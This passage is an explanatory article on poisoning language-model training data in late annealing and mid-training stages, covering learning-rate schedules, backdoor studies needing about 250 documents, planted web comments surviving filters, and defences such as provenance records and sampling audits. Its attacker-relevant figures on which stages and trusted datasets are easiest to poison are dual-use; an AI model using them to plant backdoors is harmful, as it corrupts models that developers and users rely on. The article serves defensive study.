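# Poisoned data in the annealing and mid-training phases of language model training

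## Training stages, learning rates and poisoned documents

Developers train large language models in stages. Most of the training runs over trillions of words, largely from the web. Towards the end, developers usually switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, and at about the same time they lower the learning rate, which controls how strongly each piece of text alters the model. Data poisoning means putting documents into the training text to change the finished model's behaviour in a way its developer does not want. Anyone can attempt this by publishing on the web. Researchers have a fair idea of how many documents a simple attack takes when they are scattered throughout training, but know much less about whether that number changes when all the documents appear in the last stage. A common assumption is that late text shapes a model most. If so, an attacker who can get documents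 into the last stage needs fewer of them.

### How one training step works

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half for that token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.6.

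Training lowers the loss in small moves. The training software takes a batch, often thousands of stretches of text at once, and computes the loss on it. It then works out the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. That is one gradient step, and the learning rate is the number that sets how far the weights move. With AdamW, the usual method for language models, the rule is roughly

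new weights = (1 − ηλ) × old weights + η × u

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and u is the direction that lowers the loss. AdamW averages this direction over recent steps and rescales it to a roughly constant size, so η largely determines how far any one batch can push the model. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks the existing weights slightly at every step, so old updates slowly fade.

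### The course of a run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents such a run in unusual detail. The largest of the team's six open models has about 375 billion weights and trains on batches of 34 million tokens. Its peak learning rate is 0.00014 and its weight decay is 0.073, so at the peak, weight decay shrinks the weights by about one part in 100,000 per step. Pretraining alone takes 450,000 steps.

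The run begins with a warm-up, in which the learning rate climbs from a ten-thousandth of its peak to the peak over the first 4,500 steps. According to *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the rate starts low because a freshly initialised model has large gradients, which cause instability. The rate then stays at its peak for the rest of pretraining, 15.1 trillion tokens in all, apart from a second short warm-up when the team updates the data mix. Instead of decaying the rate in this stage, the team averages the last four saved copies of the model, which has a similar effect.

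Mid-training follows, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. The learning rate climbs back to the pretraining peak and then falls linearly to 10% of that peak over 1.09 trillion tokens. It stays there for the remaining 0.8 trillion tokens while the team extends the model's context window. In post-training, the team turns the model into an assistant and agent. It applies reinforcement learning in five separate domains, merges the five resulting models into one, and finally fine-tunes the merged model on demonstrations.

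Annealing and mid-training are overlapping terms for the late part of training, but they don't mean the same thing. Annealing is the final part of pretraining, in which the learning rate falls towards zero. Mid-training is a stage between general pretraining and post-training with its own smaller data mix. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of "annealing-style phases". The difference matters because two documents can both count as "late" data and still be trained on at different learning rates. In K2-Horizon, mid-training begins at the full pretraining rate after a short warm-up, so a document near the start of that stage can move the weights as far as any document in pretraining. A document in the last 0.8 trillion tokens can move them only a tenth as far.

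### Three learning-rate schedules

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain lowering the learning rate as a trade-off between two needs. At the start, the weights are random and have far to go, so training needs large steps. Later, the main obstacle is noise in the gradient, which arises because each batch is only a sample of the data. Smaller steps spread the final weights' dependence over more batches, so the noise averages out.

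The older standard is the cosine schedule. After warm-up the rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak to a minimum, usually 10% of the peak:

η(x) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πx)

where x runs from 0 at the end of warm-up to 1 at the end of training. GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 2 all used it. Its inconvenience, as *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) points out, is that developers must fix the total number of steps in advance.

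A simpler schedule lowers the learning rate linearly from its peak to zero. Bergsma and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that this schedule beat the alternatives when each schedule used its best peak rate and the dataset size was compute-optimal. A 610-million-parameter model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 tokens per parameter with a rate that fell only to 10% of its peak.

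Warmup-stable-decay holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the emerging standard and says the decay typically takes the last 10–20% of steps. Developers can take any saved copy from the stable stretch and finish it with a short decay, so they don't have to decide the length of the run beforehand. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a longer decay, over the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens. Its rate rose to 0.00025 over 200 billion tokens, stayed there until the decay began, and then fell to a hundredth of that peak. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a version without the decay, in which the rate stays at its peak until pretraining ends, much as it does in K2-Horizon.

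The table gives the learning rate as a share of its peak at three points in a run, leaving out warm-up. For warmup-stable-decay, the rate is assumed to fall linearly to zero over the last fifth of the run.

| Schedule | Halfway | 90% through | 99% through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to 10% | 55% | 12% | 10% |
| Linear to zero | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 100% | 50% | 5% |

Relative to the peak learning rate, a document 90% of the way through a run gets an update five times larger under warmup-stable-decay than under a linear schedule. Any statement about "the last tenth of training" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the schedule.

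Other parts of training usually change along with the learning rate. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Its loss dropped when the decay stage began, but a new data mix and a longer context were introduced at the same time, and the developers note that they cannot tell from the loss curve how much each change contributed. Most published recipes have the same problem, since few developers can afford to train a large model several times to separate the causes.

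### Poisoned documents and the constant count

A poisoned document is a training document that someone has written or altered to produce unwanted behaviour in the model. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which make a model behave as the attacker planned only when a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears.

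In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which would be hard to get into the training data. Bigger models train on more text, so the attacker would need more poison for each new generation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this percentage.

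The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set, and trained three models for each combination. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to measure. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

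With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The result hardly changed between these two models, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger one.

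The timing within each run is consistent with the same interpretation. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published curves showing that the models with 250 poisoned documents stayed close to normal for roughly the first half of training. Those with 500 began to depart from normal between about a quarter and a half of the way through. The curves largely coincide when plotted against the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on so far, and they rise steeply somewhere between 100 and 250.

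The researchers suspect that the number of poisoned documents may be decisive because a model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps that include poison. Ten poisoned documents provide one such step if they share a batch and ten if each is in a different batch. In a side experiment on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the attack needed more poisoned samples when the researchers packed them more densely into each batch. They offer the gradient-step explanation as a hypothesis, and the effect appeared only at densities far above anything a real attacker would reach.

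A theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026), offers a different explanation, based on the much simpler case of a single artificial neuron on synthetic data. It derives how strong the trigger must be as the poisoned share of the data shrinks. The required strength scales as the share to the power −1/2 if the neuron cannot learn new features, and as the share to the power −1/4 if it can. If the share becomes ten thousand times smaller, the trigger must therefore be a hundred times as strong in the first case but only ten times as strong in the second. This suggests why the share might matter little, but it still matters somewhat in the toy model, so the derivation does not show that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough.

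In fine-tuning, success also depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, though the number needed is different. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden tool call (an unrequested use of an outside program) in a 4-billion-parameter model, with the numbers of poisoned and clean examples varied separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased.

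The figure of 250 documents comes from one easy behaviour and does not hold for harder ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each model through clean post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% at every size, even though they counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts worked. With a rare string as the trigger, the success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model reached 1.4% at 2,500 documents and 20% when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus.

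These figures neither refute nor support the claim that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents. At 50,000 documents the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each from a single run. Results this erratic cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues also tested their models straight after pretraining, whereas the agents had first been through post-training, which may have weakened whatever they had learned.

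The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest model in the constant-count study trained on 260 billion tokens, while K2-Horizon's largest model trained on about 17 trillion before post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. I think the constant count is well established for simple backdoors at moderate scale and a reasonable working assumption beyond that.

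### What one exposure leaves behind

In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues the poisoned documents lay at random positions throughout training, so the figure of 250 is an average over early and late ones. It cannot show whether some of them did more of the work. For that, the useful unit is the exposure: one occasion on which the model trains on a poisoned document. A document that comes up three times gives three exposures. The effect of an exposure on the finished model splits into two factors:

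final effect = how much the step teaches × how much of that survives

The learning factor depends heavily on the learning rate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples at several learning rates. At the highest rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, while a rate sixteen times lower required 90. A lower rate therefore makes an attack harder, but less than proportionally, since the number of poisoned examples needed rose only 4.5 times. The state of the model may matter too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changed during training and with model size.

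The second factor is retention. Every later step shrinks earlier updates slightly through weight decay and moves the weights in directions that may undo them. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) describe how early batches shape the weights when they are still far from their final values, and how this effect fades as the weights keep changing. They treat the final weights as a weighted sum of all the updates, where each update's contribution depends on its step size and how much of it survives later steps.

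During a decay, an exposure near the end has little training left to erase it, but it also arrives when each step is small. The rates in the table of schedules allow a rough comparison of these effects if one assumes, for simplicity, that learning is proportional to the rate. Under a linear schedule, the rate halfway through is 50 times the rate at the 99% mark, so a late exposure that survives in full still leaves less behind than the halfway one unless more than 98% of the halfway one's effect has disappeared. At the 90% mark the ratio is 5 and the threshold falls to 80%. Under warmup-stable-decay the ratio at that mark is 2 and the threshold is 50%. With a constant rate, the later exposure leaves more behind if the earlier one has faded at all. The GPT-3.5 result suggests that learning falls more slowly than the rate, so these figures probably overstate how much the low rate weakens the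 effect of late data.

Experiments with ordinary data show the same reversal. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied when the model trained on a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout the second phase of training, mixing the text in earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate was constant, saving it for the end was best.

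However, poisoned documents may not behave like mathematical text. Later web text contains some mathematics, which can refresh what the model learned, but it hardly ever contains a rare trigger phrase. Clean text therefore does not reinforce the backdoor, though it may also do little to weaken it. A backdoor also appears fairly suddenly after enough exposures, so a small effect late in training could matter a great deal if the model was already close to the threshold.

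### Three claims about late data

The claim that the last training stage is a better target for poisoning can mean that a poisoned document makes up a larger share of that stage's data, that it is more likely to be included in that data, or that each exposure to it affects the model more. People often conflate these claims, which need different evidence.

The 420,000 poisoned tokens of the 250-document attack would make up about eight times as large a share of K2-Horizon's mid-training data as of its pretraining data. But if an attack's success depends on how many times the model sees poisoned documents, and not on their share of the data, the larger share alone doesn't help the attacker. If a developer trains on a small mix three times, the model sees each poisoned document three times, so the attacker may need fewer of them. A mix used early in training would give the same advantage if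 it were repeated as often.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that text injected into a web page as a comment ends up in a finished pretraining corpus. On that basis, an attacker would have to tamper with between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents in. The odds are different for a curated mix. Strict filters may exclude almost all anonymous comments, but curators may include nearly everything from a source they favour. Selection happens before training, so these odds don't measure how strongly a document affects the model once it is included.

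The effect of each exposure to poisoned data depends on how the model learns and retains it, and cannot be determined from a training recipe or a selection rate. Measuring it requires experiments that insert the same poison at different points in a run and record the learning rate. For mid-training, Hu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it was still "unknown whether poison will persist differently in such phases".

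## What developers train on in the last stage, and how much of it can be checked

Published recipes show how small the last stage is, where its text comes from and how high the learning rate still is. From these figures we can calculate what share of the data a few hundred poisoned documents would make up, and how many documents a developer would have to read to find one.

### Recipes from 2026

In *K2-Horizon*, the 1.9 trillion mid-training tokens are 11% of the tokens the largest model has trained on by the end of that stage, and 8% for the four models that first pretrain on 22 trillion tokens. During mid-training, the team lengthens the context window (how much text the model can take in at once) from about 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and shifts the data towards long documents, reasoning, code, instructions and transcripts of AI agents at work.

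Other developers use far less data. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model from the chip maker AMD that was mid-trained on about 100 billion tokens after pretraining on 7.1 trillion. The learning rate started at half the pretraining peak and fell linearly. The team ran the stage three times on slightly different data mixes and averaged the weights of the three models. In *Agaram 2.5B*, the learning-rate decay took 6.5 billion of 50 billion tokens, or 13%.

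Developers rarely drop pretraining data altogether. The mid-training mixes of *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, concentrate on code, mathematics, knowledge and reasoning, but its developers keep some pretraining text to maintain broad coverage, reducing its share from 13% to 9% over three stages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a more gradual change. Its 20-trillion-token mix is split into phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, and the later phases contain less general web text and more code, mathematics and science. An outside firm, DatologyAI, curated the whole mix and generated more than 8 trillion of the tokens with language models.

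### The Olmo mixes

*Olmo 3* (2025), by the Olmo Team at the Allen Institute for AI, lists every source of the team's mid-training mix. The team pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5.93 trillion tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion, then trained both on a mix of 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents.

Web pages make up 27% of these tokens. Most of these pages come from the top tenth of the pretraining pages as ranked by a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages for usefulness. Code makes up 20%, mathematics 19%, questions with answers 14%, worked reasoning 8%, instructions 6% and scientific papers 5%. The team labels the sources of 57% of the tokens as synthetic, which mostly means that language models wrote or rewrote the text. Some of the questions come from forum discussions and Wikipedia passages, so part of the reference material enters the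 training data in rewritten form.

The learning rate is higher in this stage than the word "annealing" suggests. Pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model ended at a rate of 0.00003, a tenth of its peak. Mid-training then began at 0.000207, about seven times higher, with no warm-up, and the rate fell linearly to zero. It stayed above the final pretraining rate for the first 86% of the stage. Batches were also half as large as in pretraining, so each document made up twice the share of its batch. For most of this stage, a poisoned document would therefore probably have changed the weights more than the same document at the end of pretraining.

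After mid-training, the team lengthens the context window by training on another 50 billion tokens, or 100 billion for the larger model, and takes two thirds of this data from the mid-training mix. The learning rate rises back to 0.000207 and falls to zero a second time.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the earlier version of the mix, from which the team drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. The team pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it on the 50-billion-token sample in three separate runs and averaged the resulting models. Developers may also repeat text they favour. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the three samples contain a 10.7-billion-token mathematics set once, twice and four times, respectively.

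The approach was already in use in 2024. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, credit that year's MiniCPM models with the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which gives developers a natural point to change the data. They used it for Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, and raised the proportion of books, encyclopedias and academic papers during the decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites Meta, which makes the Llama models, and OLMo 2 for the now common practice of lowering the learning rate linearly during mid-training. The order of the late stages still varies. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 800 billion tokens to lengthen its context window before mid-training, while the developers of Qwen 3 lengthened the context window afterwards.

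| Model | Tokens in the stage | Share of training so far | Learning rate | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 1.9 trillion | 11% | 0.00014 to 0.000014 | Long documents, reasoning, code, instructions, agent transcripts |
| Instella-MoE | 100 billion | 1.4% | From 0.0002, falling linearly | Web, code, mathematics, science, instructions, reasoning |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 100 billion | 1.7% | 0.000207 to 0 | Web, code, mathematics, questions and answers, reasoning, instructions, papers |
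| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 50 billion per run | 1.2% | Falling linearly to 0 | High-quality general text, mathematics |
| Index-1.9B | 400 billion | 14% | 0.0005 to 0.000005 | Books, encyclopedias, papers, instructions |

### Why the data changes late, and what developers gain

Good text on a particular subject is scarce, but it can make up a large share of a short stage. The 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics from OLMo 2 would be 0.2% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, but they are 11% of its mid-training mix. A short stage also takes little compute to repeat, so developers can try many mixes on the same pretrained model. The Olmo Team tests a candidate source by training on 5 billion of its tokens together with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compares the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It tried 25 mathematics sources in 80 such runs and kept five.

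The measured gains are large, especially in mathematics. During mid-training, the smaller *Olmo 3* model's average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 in mathematics and from 19.8 to 31.9 in coding, but only from 62.3 to 66.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 10.3 points on average. Instella-MoE's average rose from 77.8 to 80.9 after Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of three runs, the best of which had scored 79.7. However, an anneal on mathematics problems did not help the largest Llama 3 model.

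These before-and-after figures include the effect of the falling learning rate, but two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the data. The Olmo Team ran the 100-billion-token stage on two different mixes. The model trained without mathematics, code or reasoning data scored 27.5 in mathematics, while the one trained without questions and instructions scored 60.8. Li and colleagues trained Index-1.9B with and without instruction data in the decay phase. It averaged 64.9 on general benchmarks with that data and 50.6 without it. They think part of this difference reflects inflated scores, because instruction data resembles the tests.

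So the data in a stage that makes up 2% to 14% of training can greatly change a model's measured abilities. But these experiments changed a substantial part of the mix, and 250 poisoned documents would be a tiny fraction of it. Neither team tested the same data earlier in training, so the results don't show that using it late made it more effective.

### The odds of finding a poisoned document

The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues, at about 1,680 tokens each, would make up 0.000084% of a 500-billion-token corpus and 0.00084% of a 50-billion-token mix. The difference is greater for the smaller Olmo 3 model, whose pretraining corpus is 59 times the size of its mid-training mix. Training on that 100-billion-token mix still takes about 47,700 gradient steps, so if the 250 documents were placed at random, nearly all of them would fall in different steps, much as they would in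 pretraining.

The larger share makes the documents easier for a developer to find. If a developer reads n documents chosen at random out of N, the chance of coming across at least one of 250 poisoned ones is approximately

1 − (1 − 250/N)ⁿ

At 1,000 tokens per document, the 50-billion-token mix has 50 million documents and the corpus has 500 million. A random sample of 10,000 documents then has about a 5% chance of including a poisoned one if it is drawn from the mix, and about a 0.5% chance if it is drawn from the corpus.

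To raise the chance of finding at least one poisoned document to 95%, the developer has to read about 1.2% of the documents, whatever the size of the collection. That means 600,000 documents in the mix and 6 million in the corpus. At one minute each, reading 600,000 documents would take 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of one person's working time. Real mixes can be harder to check. Olmo 3's documents average only about 420 tokens, so there are 236 million of them, and a check of 10,000 has a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. The reader must also recognise the poisoned document, which is easy if it breaks off into gibberish, but one that praises a particular company may look like any other page.

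Software can scan every document, but it will flag some clean ones. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. Reviewers would have to read 50,000 false alarms in the mix or 500,000 in the corpus, which would take about 830 or 8,300 hours at the same pace. A small team could manage the mix. The developer could also delete everything the classifier flags and lose only 0.1% of the clean data. A filter that misses some poisoned documents can still be useful. The attack of Souly and colleagues failed with 100 poisoned documents, so removing 60% of the 250 would have stopped it, although an attacker who expects such losses can plant more.

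### Whether planted text survives filtering

All of this presupposes that poisoned documents get into the data. The 0.13% estimate for web comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, comes from a method that its authors call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

The first is the share of web pages on which the researchers detected comments, in a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the second, they replaced the comments in copies of such pages with their own text. In 71.9% of cases, the planted text remained after standard software had reduced the page to plain text.

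The third probability is the chance that a page passes the filters of Dolma 3, the collection behind Olmo 3's training data. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the rules about length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, so 5.5% passed every filter. The rate for pages with their original comments was not much higher, at 7.2%. Evidently the result depends on the page as a whole, and a short passage has little effect on it. The researchers also examined advertisements, but none appeared in the text, because advertising networks load them separately from the page.

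Many developers now have language models rewrite web text before training, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. When researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7%, and plain claims that one company is better than another in 65.3%. This rewriting would remove most of the poison in the gibberish attack that the 250-document figure comes from, but would leave many false claims intact.

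Even small amounts of such claims can affect a model. The researchers pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens, of which 0.001% were poisoned. That is close to the share that 250 documents would make up in a 50-billion-token mix. The model preferred the company that the poison favoured in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Clean post-training then reduced the difference to 2.3 percentage points. The poison was present throughout pretraining, so the experiment did not test an attack late in training.

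HALFLIFE covers one pretraining pipeline and no mid-training mix, but Olmo 3's published document counts allow a rough estimate for its mid-training mix. The team selected 18.3 million documents, or 1.9%, from a pool of 965 million high-quality web pages. If pages with planted text are no more likely than others to be selected, their chance of reaching the mix is at most 0.13% (the chance of reaching the pretraining corpus) × 1.9%, or about 0.0025%. An attacker would then have to tamper with at least 10 million pages to get 250 documents into the mix, compared with about 190,000 for the pretraining corpus.

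The OLMo 2 mathematics set, by contrast, went into the Olmo 3 mix in full, except for test questions that the team removed, so any poisoned document in that set would almost certainly have been included. On these figures, scattering poisoned text across the open web is a poor way to get it into a curated mix, and the risk lies more in the few datasets that curators trust enough to include in full.

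### Shared datasets and what developers can do

Several developers rely on the same datasets. Liu and colleagues used the Olmo 3 mix for Instella-MoE, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes another model trained on it. The developers of Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), modelled one of their candidate mixes on the OLMo 2 version and used that version's mathematics set about twice over. A poisoned document in that set could have reached models from several organisations over nearly two years. But many people can inspect a public mix, and removing a poisoned document benefits everyone who uses the cleaned version.

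Unwanted text has already entered such datasets by accident. The Olmo Team searched its mid-training data for questions from the benchmarks it uses to test models, and found complete test or validation sets inside existing public datasets. Its software compares short word sequences from each document with the benchmarks, then checks the text around any match to decide whether to remove the document. The search needed several corrections, and an early version missed one benchmark because of a processing error. A developer can therefore search an entire mix automatically, but has to specify what to search for, and doesn't know an attacker's trigger.

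Developers choose their sources by benchmark scores, which would not reveal a backdoor either. They therefore need to know where each document came from. A useful record includes the source, the collection date and every processing step, and for synthetic text also the model that wrote it and the material it started from. If an outside firm supplies the data, the record has to include that firm's work. With such a record, a developer who finds one poisoned document in a random check can look up everything else from the same source.

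HALFLIFE recommends giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous contributions, and separating comments from the main text so that filters can judge them on their own. It also suggests comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added user text as riskier. This comparison requires stored copies, because if a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the text at those addresses can change after curators approve it. Storing a copy with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, lets a developer confirm that the approved text was the text used in training.

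To check a model's training data, outsiders need the files the model trained on. The K2 Team published its pretraining data, but for mid-training it published only the software that produces the data. Anyone can run that software, but the new documents may differ from those the model trained on, so a search of them could miss a poisoned document in the original data.

The small mid-training mix is the easiest to inspect closely, and mistakes in it take less time to repair. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model took more than 44 days, while mid-training took about a day and a half, including two parallel runs and their evaluation. A developer who discovers poison in the mix can go back to the model saved at the end of pretraining, remove the affected source and repeat everything after that point. For Olmo 3, that would mean repeating mid-training, one day of training to lengthen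 the context window and about nine days of post-training. If the poison were in the pretraining corpus, the developer might also have to repeat pretraining.

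## Which training data the final model retains best

Developers who save their best text for the last stage assume that the finished model retains late text best. They can check this by running the finished model over its training data in the original order and seeing which parts it predicts well. Bergsma and colleagues did this in September 2025 for nearly 600 training runs, with models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The models often retained text from late in training best, but not text from the very end if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then.

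### The training re-evaluation curve

The training re-evaluation curve plots the finished model's loss on each training batch against the batch's position in training. For the batch at step t, its value is

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is that batch, T is the last step and θ_T stands for the final weights. The usual training-loss curve is different. It measures each batch with the weights as they stood at that step, and it mostly falls because the model keeps improving. The re-evaluation curve uses the final weights for every batch. If all batches come at random from one mixture, none is harder than another on average, so a model that retained everything equally would give a flat line. A low point marks text that the model has retained unusually well.

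Measurements show that the final model retains some batches better than others, even when the data is uniform. It predicts the earliest batches about as well as text it never trained on, because the weights have since changed so much that the updates from those batches may no longer help, and may even make its predictions worse. This affects late batches much less. But when the learning rate approaches zero, the last batches hardly change the weights, so the final model's loss on them rises back towards its loss on unseen text.

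### Moving the same code through training

Bergsma and colleagues' main hypothesis was that the low point is also the best place for valuable data. To test it, they trained models with 610 million parameters on 45 billion tokens from a general mixture without text from the code-sharing site GitHub and 5 billion tokens from a mixture with 30% GitHub text. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, placing the code-rich tokens in a different tenth of training each time, and then measured the loss on code-rich text that none of the models had seen.

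The experiments used three learning-rate schedules, all with a warm-up over the first tenth of training. In one, the learning rate then fell linearly to zero. In another, it fell linearly to 10% of its peak. In the third, a step schedule, it stayed at its peak until 70% of the way through training and then dropped at once to 1% of the peak.

Under every schedule, the best tenth of training in which to place the code was the one where the curve was lowest on average. For the step schedule, that tenth came before the drop in the learning rate. A developer looking only at the ordinary training loss would have chosen differently, because that loss falls quickly just after the drop and makes the low-rate stretch look like a good time for special data. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the last tenth was best, although the curve turned upwards at the very end. A much smaller block would therefore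 probably do best slightly before the end, but this experiment did not try smaller blocks.

All 30 models did better on code than a model trained on the general mixture alone, but only the best placement under each schedule beat spreading the code evenly over the whole run. Concentrating data in one part of training can thus be worse than spreading it out. Loss on general text rose most when code displaced general text at the low point, so the model seems to retain whatever it is given best at that point, not just code.

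However, the code-rich data made up a tenth of training, while 250 poisoned documents would make up less than a thousandth of a percent of a run this long. The experiment supports a ranking of positions in training for a large block of ordinary text, but that ranking may not hold for a handful of unusual documents.

### The weight of one update in the final model

Part of the curve's shape follows from the AdamW rule, in which η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay and u the direction of the update. Step i adds η_i × u_i to the weights, and each later step j multiplies everything already in them by (1 − η_jλ). By the end of training, what remains of update i is therefore

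η_i × Π_{j>i}(1 − η_jλ) × u_i

where Π_{j>i} means the product over all steps after i. Multiplying the first part by λ, and dividing u_i by λ to compensate, gives the weight of update i in the final model:

c_i = η_iλ × Π_{j>i}(1 − η_jλ)

Bergsma and colleagues show in *Straight to Zero* (February 2025) that these weights add up to one if the model's random starting point counts as the first update. The final model is then a weighted average of rescaled updates, so a schedule that gives some updates more weight must give others less. The factor η_iλ reflects the size of the step, and the product is the share of the step that survives later weight decay.

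An example run has 500,000 steps and a weight decay of 0.1. The learning rate is 0.0003 for the first 90% of steps, then falls linearly to zero. At the peak, ηλ is only 0.00003, so the product is very nearly e raised to the power −λ × (the sum of all later learning rates), which makes the weights easy to calculate.

| Position in training | Learning rate, as a share of its peak | Share of the update that survives | Weight, as a share of the peak value of ηλ |
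|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 92% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The weight is greatest just before 92% of the way through the run, shortly after the decay begins. An update at 99% survives almost in full but is so small that it has about the same weight as one at 80%. The updates in the last tenth of the run have 53% of the total weight, and those in the tenth before it have 37%. The last hundredth has 0.7%, less than the 1% it would have if every step counted equally.

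These results depend heavily on the weight decay. If λ were 0.01 instead of 0.1, an update halfway through training would have a weight of 0.51 on the same scale, slightly more than the 0.49 of an update at 95%. As λ approaches zero, the weights follow the learning-rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues summarise the effect with a timescale, 1/(ηλ), which is roughly the number of steps over which AdamW averages its updates. In the example, this is about 33,000 steps, or 7% of the run. When models of different sizes had the same timescale as a share of training and the same number of tokens per parameter, their curves had nearly the same shape, even when one used a thousand times as much compute as another. With more tokens per parameter, the dip became shallower, so position may matter less in small models trained for a very long time.

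The weights in the table rank positions within one run, but they can't be converted into numbers of poisoned documents. Such a conversion would imply that an attacker needs more than 400 times as many documents halfway through training as at 92%, which no experiment supports. Each c_i is the weight of a whole batch's update, and a poisoned document is a small part of its batch. Backdoors also appear abruptly, so their success rate is not proportional to the summed weights of the updates that contained poison.

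### Correcting for how far the model has moved

The weights alone do not predict the curve. The placement test with linear decay to zero used a peak learning rate of about 0.002, a weight decay of 0.1 and about 48,000 steps. For these settings, the formula puts the greatest weight about 70% of the way through the run, but the measured curve was lowest in the last tenth.

The formula goes wrong because it includes only the size of an update and its shrinkage through weight decay. It leaves out whether the update still points in a useful direction once the rest of the model has changed. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this with a second factor:

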